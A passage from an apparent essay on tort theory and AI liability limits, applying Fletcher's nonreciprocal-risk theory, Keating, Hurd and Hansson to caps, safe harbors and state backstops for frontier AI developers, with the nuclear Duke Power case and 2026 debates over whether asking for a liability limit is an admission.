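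Fletcher based this on the idea that everyone has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everyone else, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls's principle of equal liberty. Society can allow some nonreciprocal risks, since it may need airplanes and reservoirs, but whoever creates the extra risk should compensate the people it injures. Fletcher argued against the view that victims should get nothing when an activity does more good than harm. He asked why streetcar passengers should prosper at the expense of people injured when a streetcar jumps its tracks.

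Under Fletcher's theory, a defendant may still be excused for acting under compulsion or in unavoidable ignorance. A New York court excused a taxi driver who jumped from his moving cab near a crowd of pedestrians to escape a gunman. In Utah, a company's blasting frightened the mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young, and the court dismissed the farmer's claim because nobody could have expected it. A frontier developer might plead ignorance if its model caused harm in a way that no test could have revealed, but not if it had described the danger to its investors. It might also plead compulsion, arguing that a rival would have released a similar model anyway. But commercial pressure is much weaker than a gunman's threat, and courts deny the emergency excuse to people who created the emergency.

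In Fletcher's view, an excuse frees the defendant from paying but leaves the victim's right intact, so the victim might deserve priority in a public insurance scheme. He similarly argued in a footnote that if defendants cannot afford their liability and making them pay would do too much economic damage, the just solution is to subsidize them or create a public compensation scheme, not to leave victims unpaid. A state backstop can meet that standard, but a cap cannot if victims have no other way to recover the rest of their losses.

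### Keating on who gains from a risk

Fletcher compared only the risks, but the legal philosopher Gregory Keating also compares people's reasons for imposing them. He considers risks reciprocal when they are equally likely, equally serious and imposed for equally good reasons. An ambulance driver and a street racer might create the same danger, but the racer has a much worse reason. Zipursky, in *Rawls in Tort Theory*, traces this argument to Fletcher and to Charles Fried, who described people as drawing on a common pool of risk.

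Keating also thinks that those who benefit from a risk should bear its costs. This favors strict liability for large enterprises, even careful ones, because a company can spread the cost of an accident among its customers and a victim usually cannot. Suppose the example developer has 500 million customers and the $50 billion blackout has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $500 million a year, or $1 per customer. It would be hard to justify leaving the victims with a $50 billion loss to save each customer a dollar a year.

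The equivalent charge for the epidemic would be $40 per customer. But the developer could not raise $2 trillion from its customers afterward, so it would have to collect the money in advance and pay it to an insurer or the government, as under Trout's proposed fee.

### Can anyone compare the risks?

*The Metaphysics of Modern Tort Theory* (Weston 1994) reports that critics have found Fletcher's definition vague. Fletcher himself foresaw the main difficulty, which is that a court has to group risks before it can decide whether they offset each other. One neighbor's dog probably offsets another's cat, but it is less clear whether driving a car offsets riding a bicycle, or playing baseball in the street offsets hunting quail in the woods. Fletcher admitted that this was a matter of judgment.

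In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, Hurd (2003) considers the problem fatal. Any two things are alike in some respect, so a court could group a pet ocelot with a heavy safe hanging over the sidewalk because both threaten people from above.

A developer could propose its own way of grouping risks. It could argue that everyone imposes the risk of an epidemic, because anyone who goes out with an infection exposes others to disease. The average expected cost per person gives this argument some support. If the epidemic has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $20 billion a year, or only $2.50 for each of the world's 8 billion people. A careful neighbor with a car might expose a person to as much expected harm.

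But the developer imposes its $2.50 on everyone, and almost no one imposes anything on the developer. The developer could also cause a $2 trillion disaster, which no ordinary driver could. The charge of nonreciprocity therefore depends more on the kind of harm than on the average amount. It is much stronger for the epidemic than for the $500 million hospital loss, since a hospital that keeps careless records can also harm strangers, including the developer's staff.

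Hurd also points out that a risk is a judgment based on limited evidence. An observer with complete knowledge would know that a bullet was going to miss and would see no risk. A court comparing risks therefore has to decide whose knowledge to use, which is a serious problem if a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and its critics put it at 10 percent. But courts have a similar problem in negligence cases when they decide what a reasonable company should have foreseen.

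Hurd also objects that if the unfairness lies in imposing extra risk, it exists whether or not anyone gets hurt. Fletcher's theory would then imply that people should be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms." Hurd regards this as a defect, because tort law requires an injury and because someone who never learns of a risk or suffers from it seems to have lost nothing. For catastrophic AI risks, however, charging for the risk is a serious proposal. Trout would do so directly through a fee, and Weil would do so through punitive damages after a smaller accident.

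The legal philosopher Jules Coleman objected that equal risks can produce very unequal losses. Suppose two careful drivers collide, and one walks away while the other loses both legs. Reciprocity explains why neither driver had taken more than a fair share of risk, but not why the injured one should bear the whole loss. New Zealand addresses this by paying accident victims from a public fund, regardless of who caused the injury. Coleman's objection makes it harder to defend a liability limit by arguing that AI risks are reciprocal, because the victims would still need compensation.

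More recently, Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejected Fletcher's principle altogether, arguing that two considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk and how the activity's benefits are distributed. Coleman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains strict liability by the content of people's duties. On this account, someone who uses explosives has a duty not to harm others with them, while a driver has a duty not to harm others by driving badly.

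A critic of AI developers could accept either alternative, because the developer is better able than bystanders to prevent an AI catastrophe and earns money from the activity that creates the danger. The choice of theory matters more for people who share in the benefits or help to create the risk.

### Five hard cases

The clearest case of nonreciprocal risk is a person in a country where the developer does not sell its models. Like the homeowner under the flight path, this person could be harmed by an accident but does nothing to endanger the developer. They may also receive few of AI's benefits. If Congress capped the developer's liability, they could lose part of their compensation despite having no vote in US elections.

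A rival developer is more like the second pilot, because two companies that train similar models expose each other to similar accidents. If one company's agent damaged the other's data center despite reasonable care, Fletcher would leave the loss where it fell. He would hold the first company liable if its safeguards were much weaker than the other's, because it would then be imposing more than the usual risk. The rival's neighbors would still have claims, because they do not train models.

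Whether a risk is reciprocal can depend on the surroundings. Fletcher thought *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the English case about a flooded mine, would have come out differently in textile country, where many landowners had reservoirs. Similarly, the risks companies pose to each other may become more reciprocal as more of them let AI agents work on shared networks. The risk to someone who merely lives in a city where an agent could cut off the power would not become more reciprocal.

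Fletcher set aside most injuries between people who bargain with each other, because they can adjust the price to reflect the risk. That reasoning fits some customers better than others. A hospital group could demand a discount or a warranty to cover the danger to its records. But ordinary users do not negotiate over the chance of an epidemic, and closing their accounts would make them no safer from the virus. Fletcher also treated people who take part in a risky activity as waiving some of their security. Weston calls this a "questionable leap," because two people can do the same thing without agreeing to anything.

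Still, customers' payments help fund the next model. In 1969, California's highest court made car manufacturers strictly liable to bystanders injured by defects. Fletcher saw the issue as whether drivers in general should pay more for their cars to compensate bystanders. AI customers could reasonably pay more for the same purpose.

Someone who has never used AI may still take a cheaper medicine that it helped to discover. Fletcher's comparison leaves out benefits, so this person would have a full claim after an accident. Keating and Slavny would count the benefit. If the medicine lowers the person's annual chance of dying by 1 in 10,000 and the epidemic raises it by 1 in 100,000, AI has made them safer overall, and they have a weaker complaint than someone who gained nothing. But a surgeon who saves a patient's life still owes compensation for running over that patient a year later. The drug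 company may also have already paid the developer for its help.

Future people cannot endanger anyone alive today, so any lasting danger we leave them is nonreciprocal. In a footnote, Fletcher left open whether risks must occur at the same time to offset each other. Fried's pool allows them to occur at different times, which makes sense for a driver who is later a pedestrian. But people born in 2150 can impose risks only on their contemporaries and successors. They may also inherit great benefits from AI.

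The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a technology that transforms society also affects which couples meet and which children they have. Someone who inherits a dangerous virus from our time might never have existed if we had chosen differently, so it is hard to show that our choice made them worse off. This weakens individual claims for compensation but does not make it acceptable to leave the virus behind.

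### Developers would die too

A developer's staff would die with everyone else if AI caused human extinction, so a defender of the company could argue that the risk is shared and that nobody is imposing it on anyone else.

Fletcher's example of a pilot shows that a risk can be nonreciprocal even when the person creating it is also exposed to it. A pilot is in more danger from a crash than the people on the ground, but reciprocity depends on how much danger those people create for the pilot, and they create none. The pilot also chose to fly, is paid for it and can resign. An AI researcher is in the same position, but a farmer in another country has no such choice about the risk from AI.

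Releasing a model can expose everyone to the same danger but benefit some people far more than others. Suppose a new model has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. American regulators value small reductions in the risk of death at more than $10 million per life saved, so avoiding this risk is worth at least $10 per person. If the release earns the company's founder $1 billion and gives the average person benefits worth $3, the founder's gain far outweighs the risk, while the average person has a net loss of at least $7. The founder's willingness to take the risk is therefore poor evidence that other people should accept it.

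Developers share the public's exposure to a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful that no liability rule could provide. But an executive who wants to survive may still underestimate the danger. That reason is also weaker for disasters short of extinction, because a rich executive could leave a city that had lost power or isolate comfortably during an epidemic.

### What could make the risk permissible

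No developer could ask all 8 billion people at risk for their consent, which would be the simplest justification for imposing the risk. If each person had a veto, a single refusal would block the technology, and a society that applied this rule consistently would have few technologies left. A user can accept a developer's terms of service, but not on the neighbors' behalf. Liability limits also affect what people would be consenting to, since someone might accept a risk with full compensation but refuse it under a cap or a safe harbor. A backstop would make it more reasonable to agree, but it would not itself be consent.

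A legislature can decide for people who disagree. Citizens accept speed limits they opposed, partly because they had a vote and can try to change the law. But foreigners and future people have no vote, and a majority may approve a risk that falls mainly on a minority. The legislature also has to make a real decision about the risk. Illinois's SB 3444 would have let developers write their own safety protocols, so legislators would have excused dangers they had never assessed. A safe harbor with fixed, demanding standards would have more democratic authority. A cap at least sets a public number that voters can debate. Backstops have the best claim to democratic authority, because legislators who vote for one commit their own constituents' money.

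Full compensation is the justification closest to Fletcher's theory. Under that theory, a safe harbor that leaves victims with the whole loss is unfair unless its conditions reduce the danger to the level of ordinary background risks. Neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act would have required that. Whether a cap is fair depends on its size. A $200 billion cap would not reduce what the example developer's victims could recover, but a $15 billion cap would reduce what victims of the blackout could recover by $35 billion. A backstop can pay everyone in full if it has no ceiling. Keating would object if taxpayers funded it, because the developer would keep the profits from a risk that other people were insuring.

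The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a broader answer in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starting from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. Enforcing that right strictly would make social life impossible, so he allows exceptions for mutually beneficial exchanges of risk. For example, I accept the danger of your driving in return for permission to drive myself. In his view, a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson adds that people should have as much influence over their exposure as possible without losing the benefits that justify it.

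For Hansson, each person put at risk has to benefit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify a $200 million loss to strangers by a $1 billion gain to shareholders, but Hansson would not accept this unless the strangers gained something too. Frontier AI might therefore be acceptable for someone who gets cheaper medicine from it but not for someone who has no access to its benefits. A developer or a government could help by extending those benefits, for example by providing medicines and AI services to poor countries.

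A safe harbor could pass Hansson's test if it reduced people's expected losses by more than it reduced their expected compensation. The earlier $700 million test would cut the chance of the blackout from 3 percent to 1 percent, but the developer would run it only to earn a safe harbor. Without a safe harbor, the public's expected loss would be $1.5 billion, of which it would recover $750 million on average, leaving $750 million uncompensated. With one, the expected loss would be $500 million and the public would recover nothing, but it would be $250 million better off on average.

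But if the test cost only $400 million, the developer would run it even without the safe harbor. The safe harbor would then deprive victims of the $100 million they would otherwise recover on average. The same safe harbor can be fair or unfair depending on what the developer would have done without it.

A cap could also be fair if it brought people benefits they would otherwise miss. Supporters of the nuclear cap argued that the country could not have private nuclear power without it. This is harder to argue for frontier AI, because developers are already building it without a cap. A backstop could be easier to defend as fair, particularly if developers paid for it and foreign victims could claim from it.

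### Duke Power and the nuclear cap

The main constitutional challenge to the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). Two organizations and 40 people who lived near plants under construction in North and South Carolina objected to the cap, then $560 million. Federal district judge James McMillan had agreed with them. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), he held that the cap permitted the destruction of property without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of nuclear accidents on only a few citizens. Fletcher could have made much the same complaint, since customers across the region would get the electricity.

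The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the cap as an economic regulation, so the neighbors had to show that Congress had acted irrationally. Congress had wanted private companies to build reactors, and the cap removed an obstacle. Burger also found the $560 million figure reasonable, because experts considered a larger accident very unlikely and Congress had promised to take further action if one happened.

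To challenge the Act, the neighbors had to show that it was already harming them. They argued that Duke Power would probably not complete the plants without the cap, and that the plants would heat nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. The Court agreed. On its reasoning, the cap helped create the risk as well as determining who would pay for an accident. Three justices would not have ruled on the constitutional question, and the Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) described the majority as jumping legal hurdles to uphold the Act.

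The neighbors also argued that they had lost their full right to sue and received nothing adequate in return. The Court doubted that the Constitution required any substitute, but held that the Act provided a reasonable one. Victims would have a guaranteed fund, and after a serious accident the companies would give up most of their legal defenses. According to the opinion, which Leagle reproduces, the owners of 63 reactors would have contributed $315 million, private insurers $140 million and the government $105 million. Without the Act, victims would have had to sue a utility that might win the case or go bankrupt.

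Whether such an exchange is fair depends partly on the victims' chance of winning in court. Suppose Congress offered victims of the blackout a guaranteed $15 billion in place of a lawsuit for $50 billion. The fund would be worth more on average only if they had less than a 30 percent chance of winning. In the earlier example, victims had a 50 percent chance against a developer that had skipped an important test and a 20 percent chance against one that had run it. On average, they would therefore lose from the exchange if the developer had skipped the test and gain if it had run it. Some victims might still prefer the fund because the money was certain and would arrive sooner.

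For the epidemic, the developer could pay at most $100 billion, so victims would get more on average from the fund if they had less than a 15 percent chance of winning in court. But the fund would pay them less than one cent for each dollar they had lost, compared with five cents if they sued and won.

Congress could also have combined a fund with the right to sue by guaranteeing the first $560 million and letting victims sue the utility for the rest, much as Japan does. The best reason for barring claims above that amount was that companies might not have built reactors otherwise, but frontier AI developers have not needed a liability limit to build their models.

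*Duke Power* is good evidence that Congress could legally cap AI developers' liability, but weaker evidence that a cap would be fair, because the Court asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for the law. The Court left open whether Congress must give victims something in return, so a safe harbor with no compensation fund would be less certain to be upheld. State constitutions can be stricter. In 2010, for example, Illinois's highest court struck down a cap on noneconomic damages for medical malpractice.

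### Compensation for death

All these exchanges assume that money can make up for the harm. That is reasonable for ruined machinery or lost income, and for many injuries money is the best a court can offer. After a death, the money goes to someone else. American wrongful-death awards mainly cover what relatives have lost, such as the dead person's income, so the claim may be small if the person had no close family. Fletcher called compensation a "surrogate" for equal security, but paying a relative cannot restore the security of the person who died.

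An epidemic makes this worse because it may kill the relatives too. If the whole $2 trillion loss consisted of deaths valued at $10 million each, 200,000 people would have died, and the developer's $100 billion would provide $500,000 for each death. A government could pay the other $9.5 million, but that would not help the people who died. After a much deadlier epidemic, money would also buy less, because many doctors, farm workers and engineers would have died.

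Paying people in advance would at least let them benefit while they were alive. At $10 per person, compensating everyone for a one-in-a-million chance of death would cost $80 billion, most of what the example developer can pay. But if the developer paid each person only what they would accept, it could pay poor people the least for bearing the same risk, because $10 is worth more to them.

A price for each person's risk also doesn't reflect whether people would die separately or together. If 8 billion people each faced an independent one in a million chance of death, about 8,000 would die, and the survivors could look after their families. If the same chance came from a single event that would kill everyone, there would almost certainly be no deaths, but there would be a one in a million chance that nobody survived. Each person would receive $10 in both cases, although almost everyone cares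 whether the rest of humanity survives. To justify exposing people to such a risk, a legislature would have to rely mostly on making the event less likely.

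## Does asking for a limit amount to an admission?

### The charge in September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, 2026, that the government should not give AI labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for." According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026), he said the labs wanted to slow down together in return for "a waiver on liability," and urged both houses of Congress to refuse. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make the creators of AI systems liable for what they build.

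Bessent made the charge more sharply in a CNBC interview on September 21. According to Pringle, Bessent asked viewers to imagine the labs, or "a sitting employee," warning of a 10 percent chance of an extinction-level event while the labs also asked the government to relieve them of liability. He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people."

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had made a related complaint on September 12. He wrote that if companies demand their preferred regulations before they will slow down a technology they call deadly, it "will look like blackmail of the public and the political system" (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). He also told them to stop pretending that they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability." Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs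 and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* singles out this last remark. The site has little sympathy for Sacks but agreed that liability was a key issue, because it thinks big technology companies have never properly accounted for the costs they impose on others.

But regulatory approval does not always rule out product liability. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of the riskiest medical devices blocks most state-law suits over their safety, but in 2009 it let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug. A company could therefore support an approval process for AI models without seeking immunity, and Congress would have to decide how approval would affect victims' claims.

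### What the companies had requested

Bessent did not name a company or a bill in the testimony that FedScoop quotes. FedScoop presented his remarks alongside two requests, one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one from OpenAI. Neither request was for a federal exemption from liability for accidents.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. American antitrust law restricts such agreements between competitors, and private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety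 conversations."

Bessent's description had some basis, because the waiver would have removed one kind of liability. But it would have protected companies only from claims that they had restricted competition, and victims of a blackout or an epidemic would have kept all their rights. There are other reasons to distrust the waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, and the former commissioner Alvaro Bedoya saw the request as a bid to create a cartel. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not think it needed a waiver.

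Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would require a waiver. Like the argument that asking for a liability limit is an admission, this use of the remark treats a request for legal protection as a sign that the company knows it is doing something wrong. But a careful company might also ask because the law is unclear.

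OpenAI's request was much closer to what Bessent described. It had backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would have excused developers from liability for negligence in certain disasters. But that was a state bill, and OpenAI had publicly rejected the bill's safe harbor in May, four months before the hearing. Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start.

Bessent's imaginary lab therefore combines two companies. The employee who gave the extinction estimate worked for Anthropic, but OpenAI had backed a liability shield. A weaker version of the charge fits OpenAI alone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that there might be "significant risk" if companies and governments did not change how they worked.

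Anthropic soon asked Congress for a law that could affect lawsuits. Politico published the company's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on October 16. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would displace some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This would not in itself cancel victims' claims, but it could leave them with less evidence. Under Illinois's new law, for example, an auditor's finding could help prove that a developer had been careless. The draft would replace state evaluations with federal ones, but critics complained that evaluators could certify themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

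Amodei's November proposals were further from a liability limit, since all of them would add to developers' duties. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development.

### One employee's estimate

The 10 percent figure came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company, warning that AI could kill everyone. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that the risk from existing models was low, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

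Journalists reported the estimate differently. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) put it at a flat 10 percent without proper safeguards. Pringle described a "low" chance of at most 10 percent, which turns Hubinger's minimum into a maximum and applies his comment about current models to the whole decade. Bessent's version was closer to the original, but in the same interview he went from describing one employee's opinion to describing what "they" believed.

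The charge does not depend much on Hubinger, because company leaders have given similar warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. In 2025, Amodei told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of AI going very badly, which could include outcomes short of extinction. Some people doubt that such warnings are sincere. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested that some of the messaging could be marketing, as AI companies prepared to sell shares.

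Extinction is also a poor example for Bessent's argument, since a liability shield is worth nothing when no one is left to sue. A better example is the fear in Amodei's September essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People would survive that and sue. If the damage came to $300 billion, the example developer could pay a third of it, so a limit could save the developer up to $100 billion.

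### Why companies seek limits

A company can want a limit without expecting a catastrophe. Makers of small airplanes lobbied for a 1994 law that bars most suits against them over planes more than 18 years old. A single crash was unlikely to ruin one of these companies, but they faced a steady stream of claims. In 1999, after technology companies warned of mass litigation over the Year 2000 computer bug, Congress restricted lawsuits over it, and the bug caused few serious failures.

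AI developers could have similar motives. Even a meritless suit costs money to defend, and a jury may sympathize with an injured plaintiff regardless of the evidence. Fifty states can impose conflicting duties on a company that sells the same model everywhere. A developer with $100 billion has far more to lose in court than a start-up worth $1 billion or a foreign rival with no U.S. assets, so it may want a limit so it can compete on more equal terms.

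The simplest motive for seeking a limit is that it is valuable and usually free. Suppose the example developer thought the $50 billion blackout had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. A complete shield from liability would still save it an expected $500,000 a year, which might well pay for a lobbyist in a state capital.

The Federal Rules of Evidence bar a similar inference in American courts. A plaintiff cannot use a defendant's liability insurance to prove that the defendant was careless, since careful people buy insurance too. A company that asks for a liability limit without paying for it deserves less credit than one that buys insurance, but its request is equally ambiguous evidence of danger.

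How strongly a request for a limit suggests that a developer expects a catastrophe depends on how likely other developers would be to make the same request. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to expect a catastrophe or to fear only ordinary lawsuits. If 90 percent of developers that expect a catastrophe and 80 percent of the others would ask for a general limit, such a request raises the observer's estimate that this developer expects a catastrophe from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If the developer instead asks for a limit that applies only to losses above $50 billion, and 60 percent of developers that expect a catastrophe but only 10 percent of the others would ask for that, the estimate rises to 86 percent.

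### Telling the motives apart

The size of the losses a limit covers is the most useful evidence of why a company wants it. A company troubled by frequent, meritless suits would want protection from small claims, while one that feared bankruptcy would want protection from the largest.

A company's willingness to accept strict liability below the limit is also evidence about which losses it expects. A developer that expected many accidents like the $500 million hospital loss would be reluctant to pay for all of them regardless of fault. One that expected few such accidents but worried about an epidemic might accept that liability in exchange for a cap on the largest losses.

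An offer to pay for protection would be even better evidence, because paying would cost the company money. Suppose the state would cover $28 billion of the blackout loss, as in the earlier backstop. A developer willing to pay $280 million a year for that cover may think the annual chance of a blackout is around 1 percent, although it might think the chance is lower and be paying extra for certainty. A developer that would pay no more than $2.8 million probably thinks the chance is nearer 0.01 percent. Offering a premium would make it clearer that the developer took the danger seriously, but it would also weaken the complaint that the developer was making the public carry the risk without paying for it.

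These tests give a mixed result for SB 3444. It protected developers only in very large disasters, so it would have been little use against many small suits, which suggests a fear of catastrophe. But New York legislators had passed a safety bill in 2025 that used nearly the same definition of a critical harm to set out what developers had to guard against, and whoever wrote the Illinois bill may simply have borrowed it. The threshold was also far below what the example developer can pay, which is strange if the purpose was to prevent bankruptcy.

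Under the bill, developers would not have taken on strict liability for smaller harms or paid a premium. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid conflicting state laws, which is a common and innocent motive, but a liability shield in one state would have done little to prevent them. OpenAI later endorsed an Illinois law with no shield, so it evidently did not consider one essential. The episode is reasonable evidence that OpenAI was willing to see its liability for disasters reduced, but weak evidence that it thought a disaster was likely.

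Bankruptcy also makes it hard to infer how large a disaster a company fears. A complete shield would save the example developer $50 billion after the blackout and $100 billion after the $2 trillion epidemic. The epidemic is 40 times as costly, but the shield saves only twice as much because the developer could never pay more than $100 billion. Losses above that amount give it no additional reason to ask for a limit.

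### What companies tell investors

A company's warnings to its investors can be better evidence than its lobbying, because exaggerating a danger may lower its share price. In its October share filing, Anthropic warned of catastrophic or existential risks and said its insurance might be insufficient. Those statements are more direct evidence than any inference from a request for a liability limit.

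But companies also use such warnings to limit their own liability to investors. American securities law requires a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares. If its registration statement leaves out an important one, investors who lose money can generally sue the company without proving that it was careless. Lawyers therefore list many dangers that the company considers unlikely, and they rarely attach a probability. (This produces an odd contrast. An investor could recover from a developer without proving fault because the filing had failed to mention the risk of an epidemic, while the victims of the epidemic might have to prove negligence.)

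Specific warnings are more informative than general ones. Almost any company could say that a disaster might exceed its insurance. Anthropic warned more specifically in its filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, which bears directly on whether the risk is insurable. But the filing does not show how likely Anthropic thought the harm was.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences would also help. If a developer warned investors that its models could contribute to an epidemic but told legislators that they could not, at least one statement would be misleading. Amodei has mostly been consistent, since he has described serious risks in both his public essays and his company's filing.

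Victims could usually use the filing in court as the company's own statement. They might also be able to use Hubinger's post, because American evidence rules can treat what employees say about matters within their jobs as statements by their employer. Anthropic would reply that he was giving a personal opinion, so a jury might give the post less weight. A company's support for a liability bill would add little to such a case, because it does not describe any particular danger.

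### From fear to an uninsurable risk

Even a developer that expects a catastrophe has not conceded that nobody would insure against it. "Uninsurable" can mean that insurers cannot price a loss, cannot pay it, or would not survive it. A developer may know more than insurers about its own models, but it has no special knowledge of how much capital insurers have.

A developer may also ask for a limit because insurance is expensive. If insurers offered $20 billion of cover for an annual premium of 10 percent, the developer would pay $2 billion a year. It might prefer a law that capped its liability at $1 billion. Its request would show that it objected to the price of the insurance available to it.

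The next step in the charge is that the public does not impose a similar risk on developers. Whether that is true depends on who might get hurt. Under Fletcher's test, a developer owes compensation when it exposes people to much more danger than they create for it. A limit on what a developer owes strangers is therefore more revealing than a limit on what it owes business customers, which has little bearing on the test because customers can negotiate over the risk.

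The table shows how strongly each kind of request supports these steps, assuming that a developer makes it.

| Request | The developer fears losses it could not pay | Private insurance is unavailable | Strangers are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| State backstop above all private cover | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Cap that the developer could afford to exceed | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Some evidence |
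| Safe harbor for mass-casualty events | Some evidence | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
| Safe harbor for reasonable care | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |

A request for a backstop is the most revealing because the developer has to say at what point private money would run out. The request would be more convincing if the developer could show that insurers had refused to sell it more cover. Otherwise, the developer might just want a subsidy. Altman came close to conceding that private insurance would be insufficient when he predicted in 2025 that the government would end up as insurer of last resort, though he was not asking for a backstop.

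Caps are harder to interpret. A $200 billion cap would save the example developer nothing, while a $10 billion cap would spare it money it could have paid. Developers would most like caps below what they could pay, so asking for one is weak evidence that a developer fears losses beyond its means.

A safe harbor for reasonable care is the least revealing limit to request. Negligence law already excuses a developer that took reasonable care, so the developer may only want to know in advance what a court will consider reasonable. A hospital or a toy manufacturer could ask for the same thing. The request is more suspicious if a careless developer could meet the conditions, as one could under SB 3444.

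### Proposals by scholars and legislators

Many proposals to limit liability did not come from developers. Trout's cap and CSIS's backstop are evidence of what Trout and CSIS think about the insurance market, and Senator Lummis's RISE Act is evidence of what she thinks about professionals who use AI. None of them can make an admission on behalf of OpenAI or Anthropic. If they could, Weil's proposal for punitive damages would also commit developers to the view that their models might cause an epidemic.

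A developer that drafts, funds or endorses a proposal takes on some responsibility for it. SB 3444's sponsor called the bill an OpenAI initiative, so the company has more to explain than if it had merely failed to object. OpenAI later claimed that it had supported the bill but not its liability shield. This reduces what the company conceded, but only for people who believe the claim.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also helped write the AIUC report that suggested an industry pool for catastrophic AI losses. The report is better evidence about insurability than SB 3444 because it discusses how much cover insurers might provide. Developers would have to pay into the pool, so it would be unfair to call the proposal an attempt to escape responsibility. Still, an employee who helps write a report does not necessarily commit the company to its conclusions.

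If Congress passed a liability cap after hearing evidence that victims might lose most of their compensation, it would be accepting that risk on the public's behalf. That concession would affect whether the cap was legitimate, but it would not show what any developer believed.

### The nuclear version of the argument

Opponents of nuclear power have long argued that a safe industry would not need a liability cap, because companies that believed their own assurances would accept responsibility for any accident. The companies' statements to Congress did seem hard to reconcile. The Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power* that their representatives repeatedly said a major accident was extremely unlikely, but also said they would leave the industry unless Congress limited their liability.

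The usual reply is that a tiny chance of a huge loss can be uninsurable and still worth taking. Suppose each of the 95 American reactors has a one in a million chance per year of causing a $90 billion accident. The expected loss is $90,000 a year per reactor, which is trivial compared with the value of its electricity. An insurer covering all 95 would expect to pay about $8.6 million a year, but it would need $90 billion available in case of an accident. If investors wanted an extra 3 percent a year for putting that money at risk, they would charge $2.7 billion a year, more than 300 times the expected loss.

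Insurers could reduce the charge by using the same capital to cover other risks, but the charge would still depend much more on the size of the loss than on its probability. The nuclear companies could therefore have been right on both points. The reply rebuts the claim that needing a cap proves a plant is dangerous. It does not explain why the victims should bear the loss, since a society that considers the risk worth taking could also agree to compensate them.

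Some AI companies cannot use this reply as easily, because their leaders and researchers have not described the risk as tiny. A 10 percent chance over a decade is about 1 percent a year, roughly 10,000 times the probability in the nuclear example. If the danger were extinction, a 10 percent chance would mean an expected loss of about 800 million lives. About 600 million people would ordinarily die in a decade, so even an AI that prevented all those deaths would save fewer lives in that decade than the expected loss. A full comparison would also include the benefits in later decades and everything else humanity would lose by dying out.

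A developer could reject Hubinger's estimate. In his November essay, Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice." He argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build the technology and how governments regulate it, and that the right choices could make the risk very small. If he is correct, the nuclear reply might apply to a carefully built model.

But his argument also gives a reason to be wary of limiting liability. If the danger depends on developers' choices, a cap or a weak safe harbor could make it worse by giving them less reason to choose well. A cap would change who paid without making an accident more likely if the danger depended on luck alone. Amodei's legislative principles would require precautions directly, which could partly make up for the weaker incentive, but they would not compensate anyone.

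Bessent's charge also differs from that of the nuclear critics, who accused an industry of calling its plants safe while refusing to accept full liability for them. He accused AI companies of openly describing a danger and asking other people to bear its cost. Amodei has already published his fears, so nobody needs to infer them from a bill. A request for a limit would add evidence that the company was unwilling to pay for the harm it feared, but on that point the case against Anthropic is much weaker than Bessent suggested.

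### Accepting liability that nobody could pay

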